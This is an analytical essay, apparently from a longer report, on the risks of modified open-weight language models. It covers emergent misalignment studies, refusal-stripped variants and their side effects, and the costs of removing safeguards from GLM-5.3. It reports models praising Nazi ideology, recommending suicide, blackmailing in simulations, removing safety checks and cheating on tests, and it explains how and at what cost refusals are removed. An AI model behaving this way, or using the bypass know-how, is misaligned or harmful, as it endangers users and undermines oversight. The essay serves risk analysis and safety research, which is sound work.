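The variants discussed so far do damage only when someone asks for something harmful. A refusal-stripped copy gives that person more answers, and a capability-trained one gives better help. Changing a model's weights can also alter its tendencies, meaning what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, without altering what it is able to do. A model may, for example, flatter its users, take risks with their money or give them dangerous advice.

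The argument that a variant adds nothing is only about capability. Even if all three of its premises were true, a variant that gives unrequested hostile advice to people with ordinary problems would be more dangerous to those people than the original.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected, but it also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazi ideology, said that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who complained about a husband to consider hiring a hitman.

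The researchers first reported this in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in ways the developers did not intend. To measure it, they asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model score the harm in the answers. The variant gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. A variant of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

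To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code, some to comply with harmful requests, and some on the same insecure code but with a user who had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. None became misaligned in the same way. The researchers therefore suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters more than their content. An assistant that supplies flawed code for a lesson isn't behaving maliciously, as it would be if it slipped the flaws into a customer's program. If that is right, a security firm that trains a model on clearly labelled hacking exercises runs less risk than the subject matter suggests.

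The variants trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a tester who measured only compliance rates would have found little wrong with them.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but called it "far from universal" after testing 12 open-weight models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask the questions. When Betley and colleagues required answers in code, which resembled the training examples, misalignment rose in all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds that some harmful examples do much more damage than others, and the worst ones differ from model to model. Someone who modifies a model can't easily predict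 the result from the training data, and a few ordinary test questions may not reveal it.

### What changes inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity. They broke that activity down into about two million recurring patterns, called features, and checked which ones became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One feature distinguished every misaligned model they examined from the aligned ones. In text from the internet, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later reported features with the opposite effect.

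On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. Training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a variant behaved worst on questions that the original model represented internally as similar to the harmful training data, and they reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the response averaged −0.73, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which probably makes the pattern look tidier than it is for single questions. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice,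 without changing their content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues also found that training on insecure code and training on bad advice produced different patterns of active features and different misbehaviour. Li and colleagues tested a proposed signature of misalignment other than the toxic persona feature, and found that it didn't carry over between kinds of training. Suppressing the version taken from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse. A single detector or remedy for all misaligned variants therefore looks unlikely.

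Evidence on how easily the change reverses is also mixed. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to restore a variant trained on insecure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained slightly above its original level after more training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They studied mainly one model, so their result doesn't overturn Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-4o, but it makes a quick repair less certain. The maker of a variant also has to know about the problem before trying to repair it.

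### Whether removing refusals has the same effect

These experiments mostly used training data that was harmful or wrong. Their results may not apply to refusal-stripped variants, whose makers want a model that helps the user. The closest comparison in Betley and colleagues' study supports this view. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

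Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o on 44 questions chosen because they might provoke bad behaviour, and scored 7% of its answers as misaligned. In about half of those, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. The researchers think this was probably a side effect of training the model to answer everything, including requests for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. Unlike emergent misalignment, the misbehaviour was confined to a few subjects. Further fine-tuning on harmless material written by people raised the rate of misaligned answers up to threefold, mostly through more answers of the same kinds.

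Other helpful-only models vary widely. One published version of a Qwen model often suggests crimes to its users and sometimes expresses a wish for world domination, whereas a helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves much less often, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions. Several such models also agree with users who express delusions. In controlled experiments, training models to comply with harmful requests made them somewhat misaligned, while matched training on harmless material did not. Teaching the models a consistent character along with compliance reduced the misalignment, so it is not an inevitable result of removing refusals.

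Hobbyists make most of the refusal-stripped variants they publish by editing the weights directly or by mixing methods, and there is less evidence about these variants' tendencies. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found that one direct weight edit lowered a model's score by 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but changed its scores on three general tests by at most one point. When summarising criminal cases, however, the edited model kept crucial details of the offence that the original sometimes left out.

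The most detailed study of such side effects, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), compared a Google model and an Alibaba model with refusal-stripped copies of each. Each week for 18 weeks, all four models received the same briefings and predicted whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall over the following week, making five predictions per company. The models made 21,600 predictions in total and never refused, so refusals during the task could not explain any difference between an original and its copy.

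Both copies were more optimistic than their originals. The copy of the Google model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often and the copy of the Alibaba model 7.4 points more often, in good weeks and bad. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, though stated confidence fell slightly in one copy and rose in the other. None of the models predicted share prices well, so the change was mainly in tendency rather than ability. Fafuła worked alone, tested copies from only one producer and used one task in Polish, so the result may not extend to other variants or other decisions. Excessive optimism about Polish shares is also very different from malice. But someone who let such a copy manage money would take different risks than with the original, and wouldn't learn this from the label "uncensored".

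The evidence that removing refusals makes models hostile is thin and depends heavily on the method. There is better evidence that removing refusals can have side effects that the person doing it did not want, some of them dangerous.

### Safeguards lost by accident

A maker can also remove refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, this happened even with ordinary, unmodified collections of instructions and answers. More recently, a Llama model lost most of its refusals after training on safe responses.

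*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning on harmless problems, a kind of training many developers now do routinely. The original models had complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the retrained variants complied with 60% to 95%. In a substantial share of these cases, the variant's reasoning included a justification for complying, such as that the user might have an educational purpose, usually after identifying the request as harmful.

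*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. Where harmless training had weakened refusals, the models' internal activity still showed whether a request was harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such training disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, which would also explain why refusals can be recovered.

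Not every harmless fine-tune has this effect. Some of the 138 models kept their refusals, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the choice of harmless examples matters. A maker can only find out by testing the model before and after fine-tuning, preferably with more than one test and in every language its users speak, because results can differ between tests and between languages.

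A hospital or a bank that skips those tests may publish a refusal-stripped variant as a medical or financial assistant. People who want an uncensored model are unlikely to look there. The extra risk falls more on people who would never seek one out, such as a user in a moment of anger or despair who would have given up at the first refusal but now gets an answer.

### If the tendency was latent all along

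A defender of the variant can argue, with good evidence, that the original had these tendencies too. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, so the tendency doesn't depend on anything taught in post-training. Wang and colleagues produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, and they take this as a sign that the training draws on something already present. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would bring out bad answers afterward. A tendency that so little training brings out belongs near the easy end of the latency scale described earlier.

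For a capability, that would be most of the argument, because a person who wants it could get it from the original. Nobody needs to want a harmful tendency. It affects people who chose the variant for some other reason, and they would not have gone to any trouble to bring out the same tendency in the original. The earlier formula counted only misusers, so it needs a second term:

**hazard added through tendencies = number of ordinary uses × rise in the probability of harm per use × average harm**

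This term matters most when the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, such as sending messages, running programs or spending money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies each give an agent 1,000 tasks a year, and that the original does serious damage once in a million tasks and the variant once in 10,000. The companies can expect one incident a year with the original and 100 with the variant, so the variant adds 99. In the earlier example, the added hazard vanished if conversion took no effort for anyone. Here it stays at 99 even then, because none of the companies would have converted the original in order to suffer the damage.

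Users can protect themselves by dropping a model that they see behaving badly, and most businesses would drop a chatbot that praises Nazis. Subtler habits are harder to notice, and an agent may have acted on them before anyone reviews what it did. Wang and colleagues tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, yet they were more likely than comparable models to remove safety checks when doing so helped with their task. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can behave normally until a particular word appears in a request.

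Nobody knows how much these tendencies raise the probability of harm in real work. Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict practical harm, and a rate of 20% on provocative questions can't be used as a rate per task. The original model can also do harm. Anthropic found that leading models without outside modification sometimes resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in simulated workplaces, though it has since reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail. Three helpful-only or refusal-stripped models, including the version of Claude Sonnet 4, showed some misaligned behaviour in a test based on those simulations. To estimate the added hazard, a tester would have to run the original and the variant through the same long tasks, without asking for anything harmful, and count how often each did damage.

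## How much skill, data and computing power the conversion takes

Someone who wants a model without refusals has to make one or find one. The argument that a variant adds no danger assumes that making one takes almost no skill, data, computing power or time. The maker also needs machines to run the model, and for a large model these can soon cost more than the conversion.

### Where the costs fall

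Removing refusals and training a model in a dangerous field differ most in the data they require. Removing refusals takes little material, none of which has to contain dangerous information, because the original model already has the knowledge. Training the model in a new subject requires material that teaches that subject. Even the fairly harmless biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues drew on cost its makers over $200,000. Training in hacking requires many practice tasks that a program can mark, and OpenAI's researchers had only 264 when they tried to make gpt-oss a better hacker.

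Stripping a model's refusals also takes different skills from training it on new material. A programmer can remove refusals without knowing any virology, but would struggle to tell whether a set of virology texts was accurate enough to train on. Anyone with a credit card can rent chips within an hour, but would need longer to find a virologist willing to help with a crime.

| | Removing refusals | Training in a dangerous field |
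|---|---|---|
| Skill | Handling large models, though software now does much of the work | Advanced training methods and knowledge of the field |
| Data | Little, and none of it dangerous | Specialised texts or many practice tasks |
| Computing power | About $1,200 to $4,400 for GLM-5.3 | A seven-figure budget in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss |
| Time | Minutes for a small model, probably days for a very large one | Probably weeks or months |
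| Running the result | As for any model of that size | The same |

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

The most useful recent figures are for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Axios reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, letting only selected security partners use the model. About a month after the weights came out, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tried three ways of bypassing those safeguards in simulated tests. Vonk reports the results for each method, based on 50 runs each.

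| What the testers relied on | Runs in which GLM-5.3 complied | Further gain from changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages to the model | 64% | 36 points |
| Control over how the model runs, with its weights unchanged | 92% | 8 points |
| Changed weights | 100% | – |

Changing GLM-5.3's weights took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. (A GPU hour is an hour's use of one of the specialised chips that run AI models.) According to Vonk, Anthropic estimates that a team experienced in the task would need closer to 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards. It did no worse on science questions.

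How much a user gained from the $4,400 conversion depends on what they could already do. For someone who makes plain requests and gives up when the model refuses, compliance with clearly harmful requests rose from under 10% to at least 88%. Someone who could get round refusals with ordinary messages gained 36 points in the simulated scenario, and could have got much of that without the conversion by trying again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 95% of the time. But a model that has refused a request may well refuse it again, so the true figure is probably lower.

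For someone who controlled how the model ran, changing the weights raised the success rate by eight points, or four runs out of 50, and even that gain could be luck. If the two methods worked equally well and produced four failures between them, all four would fall among the runs with unchanged weights about one time in 17. The perfect score may also overstate how reliable the method is, since a method that works 94% of the time would still succeed in all 50 runs about one time in 20.

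The third premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs. The original doesn't have to be easy to convert if there is another easy way to get the same help from it. A skilled user of GLM-5.3 had such a way, and the altered copy mainly added convenience. It answers plain requests, even from people who have never heard of the other techniques.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells closed-weight models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. An October 2026 article on the news site Newsroom America describes substantial commercial interests in the wider dispute, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution and Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more open American models. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run these models.

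Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Other people put modified copies of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release, so outsiders could clearly do the work. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, had already said that people who run their own copy of GLM-5.2 can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. Neither fact confirms the price, but another laboratory could check it by repeating the work.

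Fasano and colleagues' own interests may have affected their wording more than their numbers. They write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", although the model refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests. That description is too harsh unless the user knows how to get round a refusal.

### What the $4,400 leaves out

Both of Anthropic's estimates work out at $2 per GPU hour, so they appear to cover only computing. A specialist's wages for the same work could easily come to more. If a practised team needs 600 GPU hours instead of 2,200, nearly three-quarters of the computing went on finding out how to do the job. Anthropic's researchers work with large models for a living, and a less experienced group might spend more than they did or fail altogether.

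At 2,200 GPU hours, the work would take about nine days on ten GPUs and under a day on a hundred.

Running the converted model is a continuing expense. GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes ten of them just to hold the model. Renting them at $2 an hour each costs $480 a day, so after just over nine days the rent exceeds the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on the conversion. Compressing the weights further can roughly halve the number of chips needed, usually with some loss of quality.

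People who use the original don't have to pay to run the chips, because they can send requests to Z.ai's own service. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, estimates in *GLM-5.3* that a million tokens of output would cost 28 yuan, or about $4, if Z.ai kept its previous prices. Running ten chips for an hour costs $20, which would buy five million tokens at that price, far more than one person's session would normally produce. A lone user with a private copy therefore pays for chips that are mostly idle, while a business can divide the cost among hundreds of customers. The private copy does keep the user's requests hidden from Z.ai, which can see what customers of its service ask.

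Capability training costs far more. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, more than 200 times what Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3, even though gpt-oss is less than a sixth of GLM-5.3's size. That budget was based on what an attacker could afford, so useful training may cost less. Still, nothing in the GLM-5.3 results suggests that a few thousand dollars would buy a large gain in skill.

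Older estimates of what it takes to remove safeguards were much lower. In 2023 and 2024, researchers undid models' safety training with a few harmful examples. Casper and colleagues write that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

The difference from Anthropic's figure may be mostly due to model size. The resistant models that Casper and colleagues have in mind include those of O'Brien and colleagues, which have 6.9 billion weights each. GLM-5.3 has about 109 times as many. If computing costs rose in proportion to size, a $40 job on the small model would cost about $4,400 on the large one. The match with Anthropic's figure is partly a coincidence, because the methods differ and many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but it suggests that the higher cost comes from bigger models rather than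 from refusals being harder to remove.

### Ready-made tools and hosted copies

Much of the know-how is now built into software. The Irish Times described tools that strip the refusals from Meta and Google models in minutes, and users don't have to understand what the tools do to the weights. Most of the producers 10a Labs counted had published only one variant, which suggests that the work doesn't require an experienced team.

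Someone using a tool still needs the hardware, however. A hobbyist with a good home computer can convert and run a small model, but GLM-5.3 won't fit on it. The models that need the least hardware to convert contain the least knowledge, and someone who wants the most capable variant has to rent a good deal of equipment and get it working together.

Services that run a refusal-stripped variant for their customers also remove that obstacle. A company that sells access to a variant, like the one 10a Labs described, pays for the conversion and spreads the cost of running the model across its subscribers, who need no more skill than users of any other chatbot. Subscribers have to trust the company with their requests, which a person planning a serious crime might prefer not to do, although someone who wants help with scam messages may not care.

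Tools and services help less with capability training. Ordinary fine-tuning software is free, but the user still has to assemble the training material and judge whether the model has improved. In biology, this can require laboratory work.

### Attempts to raise the cost

Developers of open-weight models can't stop people from changing the weights, but they can try to make harmful changes harder. The most direct method is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, measures how well it works and adjusts the weights to make the next attack less effective. After enough rounds, the model should take a long time to retrain for harmful purposes.

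Defences against harmful fine-tuning have a weakness: the developer has to guess what the attacker will do. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) cites studies in which simple variations on the expected attack defeated two leading defences. Their designers had assumed that an attacker would have to fine-tune the model to make it harmful, so nobody had tested the defences against methods that involve no training. When the researchers did, those methods worked too. One combination of two defences held up better than the rest.

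Defences are also hard to compare with one another. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. To provide a common standard, it tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. This appears to be the work behind the University of Waterloo's announcement that all 21 models could be modified to get past their safeguards.

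Many studies measure a model's resistance to fine-tuning by the number of training steps it withstands. This can make a defence sound stronger than it is, because the computing for 10,000 steps on a small model may cost an attacker very little. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attacks with those in earlier studies of models with more than a billion weights, and concluded that their filtered models had withstood more fine-tuning than anyone had previously tested. They caution that the earlier figures show how long researchers trained the models, which was sometimes much longer than a successful attack needed.

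The same resistance would deter more attackers if the model were large. If a defence forced an attacker to do 100 times as much computing, a 40-cent attack on a small model would cost $40, which would deter almost no one. The $4,400 conversion of GLM-5.3 would cost $440,000, and many groups would give up. This calculation assumes that the attacker keeps using the method the defence was designed to resist, which the evaluations of 2025 and 2026 give little reason to expect.

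Filtering the pretraining data depends less on guessing the attacker's method, but while it makes knowledge harder to restore, it does little to make refusals harder to remove. It would also be difficult to apply to hacking, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming that legitimate users want the model to have.

Most developers haven't measured how much skill, data or computing power the conversion takes before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Z.ai's two weeks of extra work on GLM-5.3 may have made the model refuse more often, but modified copies soon appeared online anyway.

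### Whether small obstacles matter

People who accept these figures can still disagree about how much they matter. Some argue that a few thousand dollars is too little to deter a determined attacker. Criminal groups that extort money from companies already pay for servers, stolen passwords and staff, and a state agency would hardly notice the expense. Others reply that determined attackers are rare. Most people who might misuse a model are neither skilled nor patient, and an obstacle that would delay a professional by less than a day may stop them altogether.

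Considering how often the attacker expects to use the variant resolves part of the disagreement, because the attacker pays for conversion only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang has a 1% chance of extorting $50,000 from each company it attacks, provided the model complies. Each attempt is worth $500 on average, so the gang would recover the $4,400 cost of conversion after nine attempts. A person with a grudge against a single company would probably lose money.

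That sum overstates the benefit, however, because the gang could have used the original. If the original complied 64% of the time, each attempt with it would be worth $320, so the variant would add $180 per attempt and take 25 attempts to pay for itself. If the original complied 92% of the time, the variant would add only $40 per attempt and take 110 attempts to pay for itself, before counting the cost of running it. A sensible criminal might decline to convert the model even if they could easily afford to. A low rate of conversion therefore wouldn't prove that the cost had deterred anyone, since some people will have found that they didn't need to convert the model.

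Some evidence from real hackers suggests that small obstacles influence people's choices. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could talk GLM-5.2 into helping them, so they evidently cared about ease. But the obstacle seems to have sent them towards an easier way to get the same help, and it isn't clear that it stopped any of them.

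Few of the people who could make variants do. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers over about two years, while the larger gpt-oss model alone had more than three million downloads a month. These figures only weakly support the view that most people won't go to the trouble. Many downloads come from automated systems or repeat users, most users don't want a model without refusals, and people who convert a model for a crime are unlikely to publish the result.

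Actual attacks would be better evidence. Donweb, a web-hosting company, reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the GLM-5.3 model by October 6, 2026, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Converting the model costs $1,200 to $4,400, so if cost were the only thing preventing a wave of attacks with it, some should have happened by then.

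But a month is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have someone trace it to a particular model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that once a developer has released a model's weights, people can run copies that nobody monitors, so victims may never learn which model an attacker used. And if there really were few attacks, that might be because it is hard to choose a target, get into its network and collect the money, none of which depends on the price of removing refusals.

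A trial could distinguish between these explanations better than counting downloads or incidents. AISI grades its hacking tasks by the expertise they require, from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, up to expert. Researchers could recruit people at each level, give them an original model and a fixed budget, and set them harmless tasks that the model had been trained to refuse. Some participants would also get a conversion tool, and others a finished variant. If the data analysts did nearly as well with the original as with the finished variant, conversion would take them as little money and effort as the third premise requires. If they did much worse, the few thousand dollars and the effort that conversion takes would offer some protection, even though the experts got past the refusals in an afternoon.

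## Open weights: what a ready-made variant changes

A published variant of an open-weight model can add hazard because many people who have the original would never modify it themselves. This is true even though anyone who misuses the variant could also have downloaded the original.

### One conversion, many copies

Anthropic spent $4,400 converting GLM-5.3. Once one person publishes a converted version, everyone else can download it instead of paying to make their own. At one byte per weight, the download takes about 17 hours on a 100-megabit home connection and requires no knowledge of how language models work.

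The person who pays for the conversion may not want to harm anyone. A criminal who converts a model privately has to expect enough profit to cover the cost, and under the invented figures used earlier, someone with a grudge against a single company would probably lose money. When a hobbyist publishes a variant for fun, nobody else has to pay for the conversion. The person with the grudge might then use the variant just to avoid rewording requests.

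A free download doesn't make a large model cheaper to run, and GLM-5.3 still needs about ten data-centre chips. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe predicts that criminals will sell one another access to privately run open models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords. A model small enough to run on a laptop doesn't require such a service, so the download alone removes nearly every obstacle.

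Nobody can take back a published variant. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the open release of a model with dangerous abilities as creating "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If the original model is also open, the variant's permanence matters mostly to people who couldn't have made one themselves, because everyone else could make another from the original, which can't be taken back either.

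### Experts and later copies

Skilled groups gain almost nothing from a published variant. A team that already knows how to convert GLM-5.3 would save about $1,200 in computing. Anthropic spent $4,400, but that was while working out the method. Some groups would rather make their own than trust a stranger's copy, which might work badly or contain a hidden fault.

The second variant of a model also adds far fewer misusers than the first. In the earlier invented example, a variant that everybody knew about added 90 misusers. Suppose instead that each variant reaches 60% of the people who would use one, independently of the others. The first then adds 54 misusers, the second 22, the third 9 and the tenth about 0.01. The real decline is probably steeper, because people who search for an uncensored model usually find several at once, while people who never search find none.

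A later variant can still matter if the earlier ones worked badly, or if it is the first that fits on an ordinary computer. When a developer releases a more capable original, its first usable variant matters too. The first usable refusal-stripped copy of GLM-5.3 took days to produce and gave novices capabilities that thousands of copies of older models could not. How quickly someone makes such a copy of each new leading model is therefore a better guide to the hazard than the number of variants online.

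### The dispute over Hugging Face

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face carried tags indicating that somebody had removed their refusals, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. 10a Labs had counted 3,471 up to early March, but it left out repackaged copies, while a count of tags includes any model that uploaders choose to label that way. The two figures therefore don't show that the number nearly doubled.

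Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A refusal-stripped variant may do all of these things on request even though nobody designed it to. In early October the company took down a copy of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. It left up the same maker's other variants, including another refusal-stripped copy of GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting some conditions. Stokel-Walker also found models that other makers advertise for attacks, including one whose maker claims it has produced working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond to questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

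A rule about what a model is designed for is easy to get around, because a maker can change the description and upload the same weights. The description does add somewhat to the hazard, since advertising a model for attacks helps would-be attackers find it. But the site has so many substitutes that removing one copy protects hardly anyone.

The maker of the remaining GLM-5.3 copy says it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic's converted copy refused between 2% and 12%. These rates were measured on different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a novice who downloads a stranger's copy gets a much less compliant model than a leading laboratory can make.

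Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that such a collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks it is different to offer the models to everyone without restriction. He thinks there may need to be "some conversations" with Hugging Face about it.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops a tool that removes refusals, and calls the training that produces them "censorship". Weidmann thinks removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the dispute, reports that Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. Woodward agrees that the models help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the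 possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because makers lose control of a model once they publish it.

Weidmann's description of what the change does to a model fits the measurements, which show that variants have about the same knowledge as their originals. But Woodward is concerned with how many people the variant reaches, which that description doesn't address. The fact that most users are researchers does little to reduce that concern. If 100,000 people download a variant and 99% of them are harmless, the hazard depends on the other 1,000 and on how many of them would have given up without it.

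Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusal works inside a model, told Transformer, "I honestly feel a bit torn." According to 何, Arditi wants a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with nearly every restriction removed. Researchers would look for ways to customise a model while keeping some of its safeguards. A security firm might then have a model that discusses malware freely but still refuses to help with nerve agents. With open weights, anyone could strip such a model further, so this approach wouldn't stop someone determined to misuse it. But it could reduce demand for fully stripped copies among people with honest reasons to want one, and so reduce the number of hobbyists who make them.

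### Publishing a more capable variant

Training a model to be more capable costs far more than removing its refusals, so publishing a capability-trained variant saves others a much larger expense. The attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget, which is beyond most criminals who could spend a few thousand dollars on removing refusals. If a company pays for the training and publishes the weights, as in METR's example of a biology start-up, even skilled groups gain capabilities they didn't have.

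The invented example assumed that a variant could add misusers but couldn't make any one of them more harmful. Suppose instead that a capability-trained variant raises the harm an expert can do from 100 units to 150. The same nine expert misusers then do 450 more units of harm. The refusal-stripped variant added 540 units, none of it through experts.

Later copies are also less likely to be redundant when the training adds skills. Two refusal-stripped copies of one model do much the same thing, but a copy trained on hacking and a copy trained on virology have different skills, and somebody can train either one further. Refusals do little to prevent misuse of these skills, because removing refusals costs much less than the training did.

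GLM-5.3 is an example of this, though it came from the original developer. Z.ai paid for the extra training and then gave away the result, which outsiders have found far better at attacks than GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. Anyone who already had GLM-5.2 could get that improvement by downloading the new model.

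### How far open models trail closed ones

How much danger a variant adds also depends on what else attackers could use, and the strongest models are closed. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It based the estimate on tests of GLM-5.2, an open model. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. CAISI independently rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was also four months older.

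UK AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the big jump made in April by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For a few weeks it looked as if they might not. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, beat GLM-5.2 on the same simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack once. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 tasks built around flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. A model that is a few months behind can therefore make progress towards an attack but fail to complete it.

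GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI's assessment, published on September 17, found the model to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking, as Fasano and colleagues report. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, the test that includes those 41 tasks, while Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in CAISI's July test. If CAISI scored both tests in the same way, an open model had caught up with April's leading closed model on that one measure in under five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates are largely compatible, since they cover different tests and the leading closed models improved in the meantime.

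Some of these scores may overstate GLM-5.3's ability. The security company Irregular tested whether the model could find flaws that researchers had deliberately inserted into open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what somebody has changed. This wouldn't reveal a flaw that was already in the published code, which is the kind real attackers usually look for. Closed models also use memorised code, so this affects the absolute scores more than the gap between closed models and GLM-5.3.

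The practical gap between open and closed models is smaller for an attacker than the measured one, because CAISI tests American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which most attackers can't do. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of runs never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on, though other researchers have found jailbreaks for some closed models. An open model half a year behind may therefore be the best one a particular criminal can use. It may also be cheaper. UK AISI paid about $85 for each long run on the simulated network with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

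The lag also gives defenders perhaps half a year, after a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, to fix such flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them too. Anthropic says it gave Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that head start.

### Whether the harm has appeared

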